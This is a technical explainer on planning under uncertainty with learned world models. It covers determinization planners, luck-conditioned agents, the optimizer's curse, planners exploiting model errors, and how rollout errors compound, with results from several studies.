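V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s' | s, a) V(s'),

where the planner chooses the action and then averages over what may follow. The optimistic planner replaces this with

V(s) = maxₐ maxₛ′ V(s'),

where s' ranges over every outcome that can follow the action. The second maximum gives the planner control over chance. The error compounds over several steps. A plan that needs five separate 10% outcomes succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, yet this planner considers it as good as a certain success.

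Keeping only the most likely outcome fixes this example, because the gamble then appears to lose 20. But the same method makes an action that gains 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 otherwise look like a gain of 20, when its expected value is −82. A planner that used the average reward would choose correctly in both examples, because nothing happens after the reward is received. Averaging fails when the planner averages states, such as the positions of cars, and then calculates the reward from the averaged state.

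### How a planner without probabilities won a probabilistic contest

Despite these flaws, FF-Replan, a planner that ignored probabilities, won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) explain how it worked. The competition supplied an exact description of each problem, including the probability of every effect of every action. FF-Replan rewrote this description so that each action had only its most likely effect, then gave the result to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems. It followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then made a new plan from the new state.

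A later version turned every possible effect into a separate action. If picking up a block could either succeed or drop it on the table, FF had two actions, "pick up" and "drop", and could use whichever one helped its plan. When the plan used "pick up", the real robot hand might still drop the block, and the program would then plan again.

Both versions did very well on stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failure only causes delay. FF was so much faster that they could solve large problems most probabilistic planners could not. The second version was tested after the 2006 competition on its nine types of problem, and had the highest success rate on five and the second-highest on the rest.

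FF-Replan did much worse on some problems where a mistake could make the plan fail. In one, a car can take either of two routes to its destination. Every drive carries a small chance of a flat tyre, and only one route has spare tyres. The best planner in the 2004 competition succeeded in all 30 trials, while each version of FF-Replan succeeded in 7. In a puzzle with exploding blocks, the two versions succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 trials, though no other planner succeeded in any.

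Optimism can also be useful. In one travel problem, each journey needs a "complete" action that rarely works, so the traveller has to keep trying. In the version with only the most likely effects, the action never works, and the planner failed all 30 trials. In the optimistic version, the action works on the next try, so the planner kept trying and succeeded in all 30.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, describe the problems that expose the weakness of a planner that considers only one future. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarizes their conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which route it follows. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, and the agent must be able to make it less likely by choosing carefully.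 The risky action must have some chance of reaching the goal, since even a deterministic planner would avoid an action that had none.

One example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works. Climbing down alone is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely effect of each action treats climbing down as safe and chooses it. A planner that treats each possible effect as a separate action also chooses to climb down, because it can pick the "climb down safely" version. Replanning can't help after a fall because the fall is fatal.

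A third conversion keeps some information about the odds by giving each effect a cost of −ln p, where p is its probability. Adding these costs along a plan corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the single most likely path to the goal. For the climber, a safe descent has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call for help.

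This can still fail when an action has several good outcomes. Suppose one road reaches the goal half the time and is fatal otherwise, while another leads at random to one of three paths, all of which reach the goal. Each of those three paths has a probability of only 1/3, so the planner compares 1/2 with 1/3 and chooses the first road.

One fix is to draw the outcomes of actions at random before planning. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) did this in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, and their planner did better than FF-Replan on many problems. It draws a random future in which the result of every action is already fixed, finds a deterministic plan for it, and repeats this for many futures. The planner can no longer choose a lucky outcome, because each outcome comes up only as often as it would really occur. In the gamble above, about one future in ten contains a win.

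Planning separately for each sampled future can overestimate the value of an action, because each plan can rely on information the agent won't have when it acts. Suppose a room contains two boxes, one worth 10 and the other −10, and the agent can instead take a certain payment of 5 for staying outside. In every sampled future, the plan picks the good box, so entering always appears to be worth 10. But the agent has to guess which box is good, so entering is worth 0 on average, which is less than the payment for staying outside.

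### Asking for a high return

Luck can mislead an agent even if it has no explicit world model. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use it, an operator enters a high return and carries out the predicted action.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why this can fail. By Bayes' rule, the network learns

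p(a | s, R) ∝ p(R | s, a) p(a | s),

where R is the return. This is the probability that someone who received R had taken action a, which is different from the probability that a will lead to R. In records of the gamble that pays 100 or loses 20, everyone who received 100 had gambled. An agent asked for 100 will therefore always gamble, and will lose 8 on average. The prediction is correct, so more data doesn't change it.

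Their own example shows that asking for a modest reward can fail too. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third is also a gamble. In records of people choosing at random, two thirds of those who received exactly 1 took the safe action and one third took the second. An agent asked for 1 copies these proportions, so its average reward is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

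Paster and colleagues prove exactly when such a request can be met reliably, assuming unlimited data and a perfect learner. Knowing that a trajectory met the goal must tell you nothing extra about how the world responded to the actions in it:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal met).

A return of 100 fails this test because the gamble paid off in every trajectory that reached that return, but overall it pays off one time in ten.

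The ESPER method replaces each trajectory's actual return with an average that luck does not affect. First, a network sorts past trajectories into clusters. Training rewards the network when the clusters help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes it when they help a second network to predict the world's responses. This pushes the first network to group trajectories by what the agent did, regardless of how things turned out. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster and trains the agent on those labels. In the gambling records, every gamble would be labeled −8 and every safe choice 5. No trajectory would be labeled 100, so 5 would be the highest return that a user could sensibly request from the agent.

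On the three-action problem, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the agent trained on actual returns earned about 0. In a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*, ESPER scored 0.81, the other agent scored 0.57, and conservative Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions, scored 0.70. The agent trained on actual returns did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

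The third test was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column. Some of the training data came from a player who always played there, a strategy that works only if the opponent doesn't block it. ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1. The paper gives two conflicting scores for the agent trained on actual returns, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text, so the size of ESPER's lead is unclear.

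All three tests were small, with three training runs each. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its two competing networks can be hard to train. Most standard benchmarks for learning from records were deterministic or close to it. In those benchmarks, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, so an agent that relies on luck can score well.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for such agents that assumes the dynamics are nearly deterministic. In *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), Sherry Yang and colleagues trained agents on a learned summary of the future, with a penalty for including information about random events.

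Adam Villaflor and colleagues brought the idea back to planning in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their system uses separate random variables for the agent's behaviour and the world's response, then searches for the behaviour whose worst predicted result is best. Such a planner would reject the gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.1, because the worst result is a loss of 20. It would reject the gamble for the same reason if the probability were 0.9, even though the expected value would then be 88. Stochastic MuZero, a game-playing program that also separates the agent's moves from chance events, averages over those events instead.

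## Why do planners find and exploit their model's mistakes?

A planner can also fail in a world where nothing happens by chance. Every learned model is wrong about some actions, so a search for the highest score finds both good plans and plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner picks the second kind. This is a different problem from ignoring chance, and a perfect deterministic model of a deterministic world has neither problem.

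### The best-looking of many plans

Companies that choose between projects face the same difficulty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all truly worth 0, and the model's error on each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages 0.85 with three plans, 1.54 with 10, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, so it overestimates that plan's value by these amounts on average.

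Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers plans of unequal value too. Let v be a plan's true value, V the model's estimate, c the chosen plan and b the plan that is truly best. Then

V(c) − v(c) ≥ V(c) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for any one plan is right on average, so the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more.

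Overestimating plans does no harm if they are all equally good, but it can lead the planner to choose a worse plan when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 1, and the model values it correctly. The alternatives are unfamiliar plans worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have the same random errors as before. The planner picks the familiar plan only 18% of the time if there are 10 alternatives and about three times in 100 million if there are 100, so searching more of these alternatives makes a bad choice more likely.

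Estimation errors mislead a planner less when its options differ widely in true value. With three options whose values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time, and the average excess is 0.07. These averages come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made them too small in the original paper. But CEM loses much of this benefit because it draws each batch of plans around those that scored best in the previous batch. By the last round, many candidates have nearly the same value, so small errors determine which one scores highest.

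Smith and Winkler's remedy is scepticism. If plans of this sort are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of τ, and the model's error has a standard deviation of σ, then the best guess at a plan's value is

V × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 1, a plan that seems to be worth 3 but has an error of σ = 3 is worth only 0.3 on average. A plan that seems to be worth 1 and has an error of σ = 0.1 is worth 0.99, so it is the better choice. The formula requires σ for each plan, which a point predictor does not supply.

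### Which errors matter, and which does averaging remove?

An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, found that errors of this kind made up between 35% and 83% of the variation in their models' scoring errors. A model can therefore become more accurate without producing better plans. In two of their tests, further training cut the squared prediction error by 23%. This closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those of a perfect predictor when the task was pushing a block, but only 8% when it was moving a cube, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

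Averaging the scores of several models shrinks the errors that the models don't share. If five models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. If all five models make identical errors, averaging doesn't reduce them.

| Plans compared, all worth 0 | Best score, one model | Best score, five models with independent errors | Best score, five models with identical errors |
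|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

Real models fall in between. If M models have errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ, their average error has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. At ρ = 0.8, averaging five models reduces 3.24 only to 2.97.

Lu and colleagues measured this correlation for models trained on the same data by the same method, with different random seeds. It was between 0.72 and 1, so the models shared most of their error. The correlation was lower between models trained by different methods in all six cases they compared. Combining three models still raised the planner's success rate on the block-pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%. The planner averaged the models' scores, with a penalty where they disagreed. A single model that scored three times as many plans reached 89.3%, so the gain did not come from extra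 computation.

### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models* (2018), a well-known early case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

The model learned from 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each image to 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network predicted a mixture of Gaussians for the next 64 numbers, along with the chance that the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary method to find a simple policy that survived as long as possible in this simulated game, which they called a dream.

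A setting called the temperature controlled how random the dream was. At 1, the model sampled from the distribution it had learned. Lower temperatures made it stick to the most likely outcomes, and higher ones made it more erratic. After training at each temperature, the agent played 100 games of the real *Doom* scene.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
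|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the agent trained in the almost deterministic dream.

The low scores have two possible causes. At a temperature of 0.1, the model never sampled the mixture component in which fireballs appear, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent didn't have to find a flaw in the model to avoid fireballs. In other early experiments, the agent did exploit the model. It learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It could also read the recurrent network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

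Raising the temperature brings back the missing fireballs and also makes tricks less dependable, so we can't separate the two effects using the table. A probabilistic model can mislead an agent too, since at a temperature of 1 the agent still scored 277 points more in the model than in the game. The best score in the game came at 1.15, where the model's simulation was more random than anything it had learned from data. That improvement seems to have come more from practising on a harder game than from having accurate probabilities.

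The phrase "model exploitation" became standard after this paper and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Robots trained in learned models still exploit the models' mistakes. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid that had to pick up a box. In the model, the robot's policy learned to make the box jump into its grasp by moving a hand into a lifting pose. It also learned to pull the box without touching it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on the recordings. The corrected model no longer produced either effect.

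### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often an ordinary planner produces this kind of plan. They compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network. In their illustration, an image classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks as a tabby cat with 99% confidence.

Their main test models were DINO-WM and LeWM, two publicly released deterministic world models that predict the features of future images. DINO-WM takes its features from an existing image encoder with fixed weights. Its training minimises squared error (*stable-worldmodel*, 2026). LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels.

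Tian and colleagues used CEM with its released settings, under which it runs 30 rounds, tries 300 action sequences in each, and keeps the best 30. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one state per block. CEM normally uses only the plan from the last round, but Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in the simulator, each time from the same starting point. They could then compare each plan's predicted distance to the goal with the distance from the state it actually reached.

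In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. Success declined only slightly on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

By round 20 on Wall, the search was choosing candidates mainly on the basis of the model's errors. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs, but by round 20 that share had fallen to 44%.

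Tian and colleagues then tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. They added a third model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages the sampled plans, giving more weight to those that score well. For each combination, they counted the problems the planner solved in at least one round, and how many of these its final plan failed to solve. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate with and without the "round-trip check", their proposed repair.

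| Model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by final plan | Share lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
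| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

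In seven of the 13, the planner lost at least 14% of the problems it had solved, and four of those seven were on Wall. The share lost somewhat overstates the damage from long searches, because a planner that stopped earlier would have lost some of those problems too. CEM with DINO-WM solved 82% of the Wall problems in at least one round but never more than 56% in any single round, so some problems evidently switched between solved and unsolved.

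### Why the bad plans are hard to spot

A bad plan might look unusual, so Tian and colleagues tested whether any of several scores could separate later plans that failed from later plans that still worked, on problems that CEM had solved at some point. For each score, they measured how often a random failing plan was rated more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing would give 50%.

The predicted cost reached 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. A standard novelty score, the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, reached 47% and 46%. The best of several other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%. These scores fail because the planner selects plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, which is an ordinary scene. The predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image would be for 95% of the failing plans on Cube and all but one on Wall.

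The actions themselves were a slightly better sign of failure on Wall, where failing plans often used larger actions than any in the training data. The share of such actions in a plan identified failing plans 63% of the time. Clipping every action to the range seen in training raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range before clipping, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

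### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted future. A small extra network learns from real recordings to infer which actions led from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes the plan if those actions differ from the planned ones.

The states at the start and end of a five-action block are not enough to identify each action. Moving one step left and then three steps right, for example, ends in the same place as moving three steps right and then one left. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

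If r is the mean squared difference between the planned sums and the sums read back, the planner minimises

predicted cost + β × (σ_cost / σ_r) × r,

where σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two quantities over the current candidates. Dividing one by the other puts them on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the check. The network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

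The check improved all seven planners with high losses, five of them by more than chance could easily explain. On Wall, CEM succeeded 76% of the time with the check, but would have succeeded only 56% of the time if it had been stopped after its best round. The check did not significantly help any of the other six planners, and one planner's success rate fell from 67% to 52%. The check is worth adding only after a test has shown that a planner loses good plans.

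Replanning hides much of the problem. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again. By its second plan, CEM had solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, though, the check raised a replanning agent's success rate from 70% to 81%.

### The mislabelled wall

The most dramatic failures came from faulty data. In the released training set for Wall, each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because those data contained the same mistake.

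When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems that it lost fell from 52% to 5%. The same amount of extra training on the original labels made little difference. The steep decline on Wall therefore shows how much plans can worsen when a planner exploits one large, systematic error, but is a poor guide to how fast they usually deteriorate. The smaller losses on Cube are probably more typical of a model trained on sound data.

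Tian and colleagues tested whether an ensemble would catch the bad plans on Wall. They combined the released predictor with four retrained ones and penalised plans on which the five disagreed. Success rose from 39% to 61%, still below the 76% achieved with the round-trip check. If the ensemble's members all learn from the same wrong labels, they will tend to agree on the same wrong answer, which puts the method at a disadvantage here. Nobody has run the comparison on Cube or Reacher, where the errors have other causes. Tian and colleagues also tested no model that predicts a distribution, and they ran all their tests in simulators.

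### Too little search or a misleading score?

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from errors in the model's scoring by using tasks with a known solution. They compared the model's score for that solution with its score for the best-scoring plan that CEM had found. If the solution scored better, the search had missed it; otherwise, the model had overrated a bad plan.

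The cause of failure depended on the task. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, all 67 failures came from overrated plans. The distance to the goal was a good measure of success on Metaworld when Jia and colleagues calculated it from the images the robot actually reached, but it was no better than guessing when they calculated it from the model's predictions.

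Searching four times as many candidate plans raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. It didn't help on Metaworld, where successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the larger search nearly always found a plan with a lower predicted cost. Jia and colleagues also made the PushT model less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and left everything else the same. The share of failures caused by overrated plans rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

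On Wall, they blamed the search for 19 of 25 failures, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. In Tian's tests, whenever a failing plan could be compared with an earlier successful one, the model scored the failing plan higher. Both results can be true, because the model may score the failing plan above the clumsy but successful plan that CEM found earlier, and still score a direct path through the door above both. The search would then choose an overrated plan and also miss a better one.

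A small experiment in *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) agrees with the Wall results but adds little evidence. Chen varied how much effort the planner put into a single decision on PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, while the predicted cost of the failed plans decreased. Both lost successes came from the same scene.

### Errors and chance

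*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the idea of exploitation precise. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π in the real world, and Ĵ(π) for its expected total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

J(π₁) > J(π₂) but Ĵ(π₁) < Ĵ(π₂).

An agent that trusts the model would then switch from the better policy to the worse one. The paper proves that such a pair of policies nearly always exists. If the policies can vary continuously, the only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies are equally good. The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies.

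The reversal may be tiny, but the paper also gives a condition that rules out large ones. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world assign to any event one step ahead. If δ is 0.01, no reversal can be larger than 1 in both the model and the world if the planner looks at most about 11 steps ahead. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends this to about 101 steps. The guarantee is of little use for a point predictor, because in a deterministic world a single wrong prediction gives the true next state probability 0 instead of 1, which puts δ at its maximum.

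This definition also covers models that ignore chance, since they too can rank policies wrongly. But ignoring chance calls for a different remedy from other model errors. The model of the slippery cup already predicts the average correctly, and the planner needs an estimate of the spread of outcomes. In Jia's PushT tasks, replaying a recorded series of actions reached the recorded goal all 64 times, so chance played little part. A model that fails there needs better data or a warning of where it is unreliable, and estimating the randomness of the outcomes would not help.

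Even a perfect model can produce bad plans if the planner scores them badly. In a TwoRoom experiment reported in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), replacing the learned model's predictions with exact ones slightly lowered the success rate. The planner was minimising the straight-line distance between features, which sometimes gives stopping partway a better score than continuing to the goal. The learned model may have done slightly better because its errors occasionally gave continuing the better score.

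## How do prediction errors grow over a long plan?

In a rollout, every prediction after the first builds on an earlier one, so an early mistake affects all the later steps. Researchers call this growth in error compounding error. How fast the error grows depends mainly on whether the system shrinks or enlarges small differences, so a one-step error that is harmless in one system can ruin a plan in another.

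### A bound for one rollout

Let f be the model, g the true dynamics (free of chance for now), and Eₖ the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after k steps. The bound needs two numbers. The one-step error e is the most by which the model misses the next state when it starts from a true one. The Lipschitz constant L limits how strongly the model reacts to a change in its input: if two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them, for the same action, are at most Ld apart. Then

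Eₖ₊₁ = |f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − g(sₖ, aₖ)|
≤ |f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)| + |f(sₖ, aₖ) − g(sₖ, aₖ)|
≤ L Eₖ + e.

The first term is old error passed on, and the second is new error. Since E₀ = 0, the error after H steps is at most

e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH when L = 1. With e = 0.01, the bound gives:

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
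| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the rollout is. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a similar bound for models that predict distributions.

### From states to the value of a plan

A planner compares total rewards, so errors at every step count. If moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most one unit, the error in a plan's total reward is at most E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H. For 50 steps and e = 0.01, this bound is 4.1 when L = 0.9, 12.8 when L = 1 and 123 when L = 1.1. At L = 1 the bound equals eH(H + 1)/2, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it.

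The simulation lemma is the matching result for probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now. For any policy, the model's estimate of its value is wrong by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest difference between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, but the effect of transition errors grows with its square, because one wrong transition can affect every later reward.

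Even small model errors can make the lemma's bound useless. With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. The lemma's bound on the error in a policy's value is 99 for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02), and 495 for one that misplaces 5%. Lobel and Parr found that these bounds are too large because the usual proof keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives bounds of 50 and 83 for the two models.

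The bound cannot be lowered in general, because the following case reaches it. In the real world, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, the agent has a small chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. An agent that adopts the model's best policy loses at most twice the bound in reward.

The bound based on distance is more informative for a model that predicts a single outcome in a deterministic world, because any miss there counts as the largest possible error in probability.

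### Why actual errors are often much smaller

The distance bound assumes that every new error pushes in the worst direction and that the model amplifies it as much as possible at every step. If L = 1 and each step adds an error of +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total error after 50 steps is typically about 0.07 in size, compared with a bound of 0.50.

Errors may also grow only briefly. Suppose a system has two state variables, with p' = 0.5p + q and q' = 0.5q. Each step halves the existing errors in p and q, but also adds the error in q to p. The combined error can therefore grow by as much as 21% in one step, so L is about 1.21. With e = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 590. But the halving soon outweighs what q adds, and the actual error can never exceed about 0.05.

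*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) compares estimated and measured error growth in models that predict the states of 50 connected nodes. The paper estimates an amplification factor from the connections and the model's weights. When every node was connected to every other, the factor was 225, which would allow a one-step error to grow about 10⁷³-fold in 32 steps, but the measured error did not grow between steps 4 and 32. For networks with a few highly connected hubs, the factor was only 24, yet the rollouts diverged in all three runs, so the estimate was a poor guide even to which systems would diverge.

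### Error and honest spread

A prediction can be far off even when the model is correct. Suppose a robot's position changes at each step by an independent random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of its position is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0 m. The best point prediction is that the robot stays where it started. A planner given only this prediction has no information that it is less certain at step 100 than at step 1. If the robot must stay within 0.5 m of its predicted position, it has a 62% chance of being outside that limit at step 100.

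Suppose a second model wrongly predicts a drift of 1 cm per step. After 100 steps, its prediction is 1 m from the true average, and its mean squared error is 2 m², compared with 1 m² for the perfect model. One test run isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from drift and how much from chance. To separate them, the same actions can be repeated many times from the same start. The distance between the prediction and the average of the runs then gives an estimate of the error from drift, and the scatter of the runs around their average shows how much is chance.

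Systems that amplify prediction errors also amplify random noise. If each step multiplies the robot's deviation by 1.1 before adding the same noise, the standard deviation after 50 steps is about 26 m. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, the standard deviation levels off at 0.23 m. In the first system, even a perfect model could predict only the spread of the robot's possible positions, not where it will be.

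### Inputs the model never saw

A one-step model is trained on true states, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions, which may be unlike anything in the data. For example, a slightly wrong prediction might place part of a cup inside the gripper. No recording contains such a state, so the model has no basis for predicting what follows. L in the derivation above has to cover these states too, and a network may react to them much more sharply than to familiar ones.

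*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback increases prediction error for quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. It compared a model's error when running on its own predictions with its error when given the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio of the first error to the second was about 2.4 for a network that predicted the drone's physical state directly and about 1.4 for a JEPA-style model that predicted encoded features. The JEPA-style model had trained on its own 20-step rollouts, which may explain part of its advantage. The ratio also includes ordinary amplification of earlier errors, which would occur even if the model were equally accurate everywhere.

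### What determines the size and shape of the error?

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, the most systematic study of these effects, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) varied one feature of a problem at a time. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables and a parameter, ρ, that set the factor by which a deviation shrinks or grows per step in the long run. They trained networks on 100 trajectories with random actions and tested them on 100 others. They also simulated a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and used recordings from a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking robot. The models included deterministic networks, ensembles of probabilistic networks, linear models and a baseline that always predicted zero.

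The system's own dynamics had the most effect on how the error grew. The error soon levelled off when ρ was below 1, as the bound for L below 1 would suggest, but grew too fast to plot when ρ was above 1. More random noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Adding state variables had little effect as long as the dynamics stayed equally stable. No type of model was the most accurate on every system.

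An error curve can be flat even when the predictions are poor, however. On the linear system, always predicting zero was about as accurate as using a neural network. One reason is that Lambert and colleagues gave the actions a new, random effect in every trajectory, which no model could have learned. When they removed the actions' effect, the error fell about a hundredfold. They also note that errors usually level off only after the predictions have become useless for control. Their probabilistic models passed only the average prediction on to the next step, so the study does not show how well sampled rollouts would represent the spread of possible outcomes.

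Newer models, which predict features or video, still drift. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three feature-predicting models on long simulated robot tasks. Their predictions looked similar early in the rollouts, but by step 100 those of a LeWM-style model were badly corrupted in all three examples. According to *ABot-World-0* (2026), when video generators run past the rollout length used in training, images can lose quality, objects can change identity and motion can stop.

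Stability seems to matter for video too. *Clean Forcing* (2026) reports that a video world model drifted when the camera moved but not when it stood still. A correction reduced that drift by 48% and a driving model's drift by 60%. The driving videos also contained 17% less motion, which may have made them easier to keep sharp. These measures concern image quality, not whether the videos show the right events.

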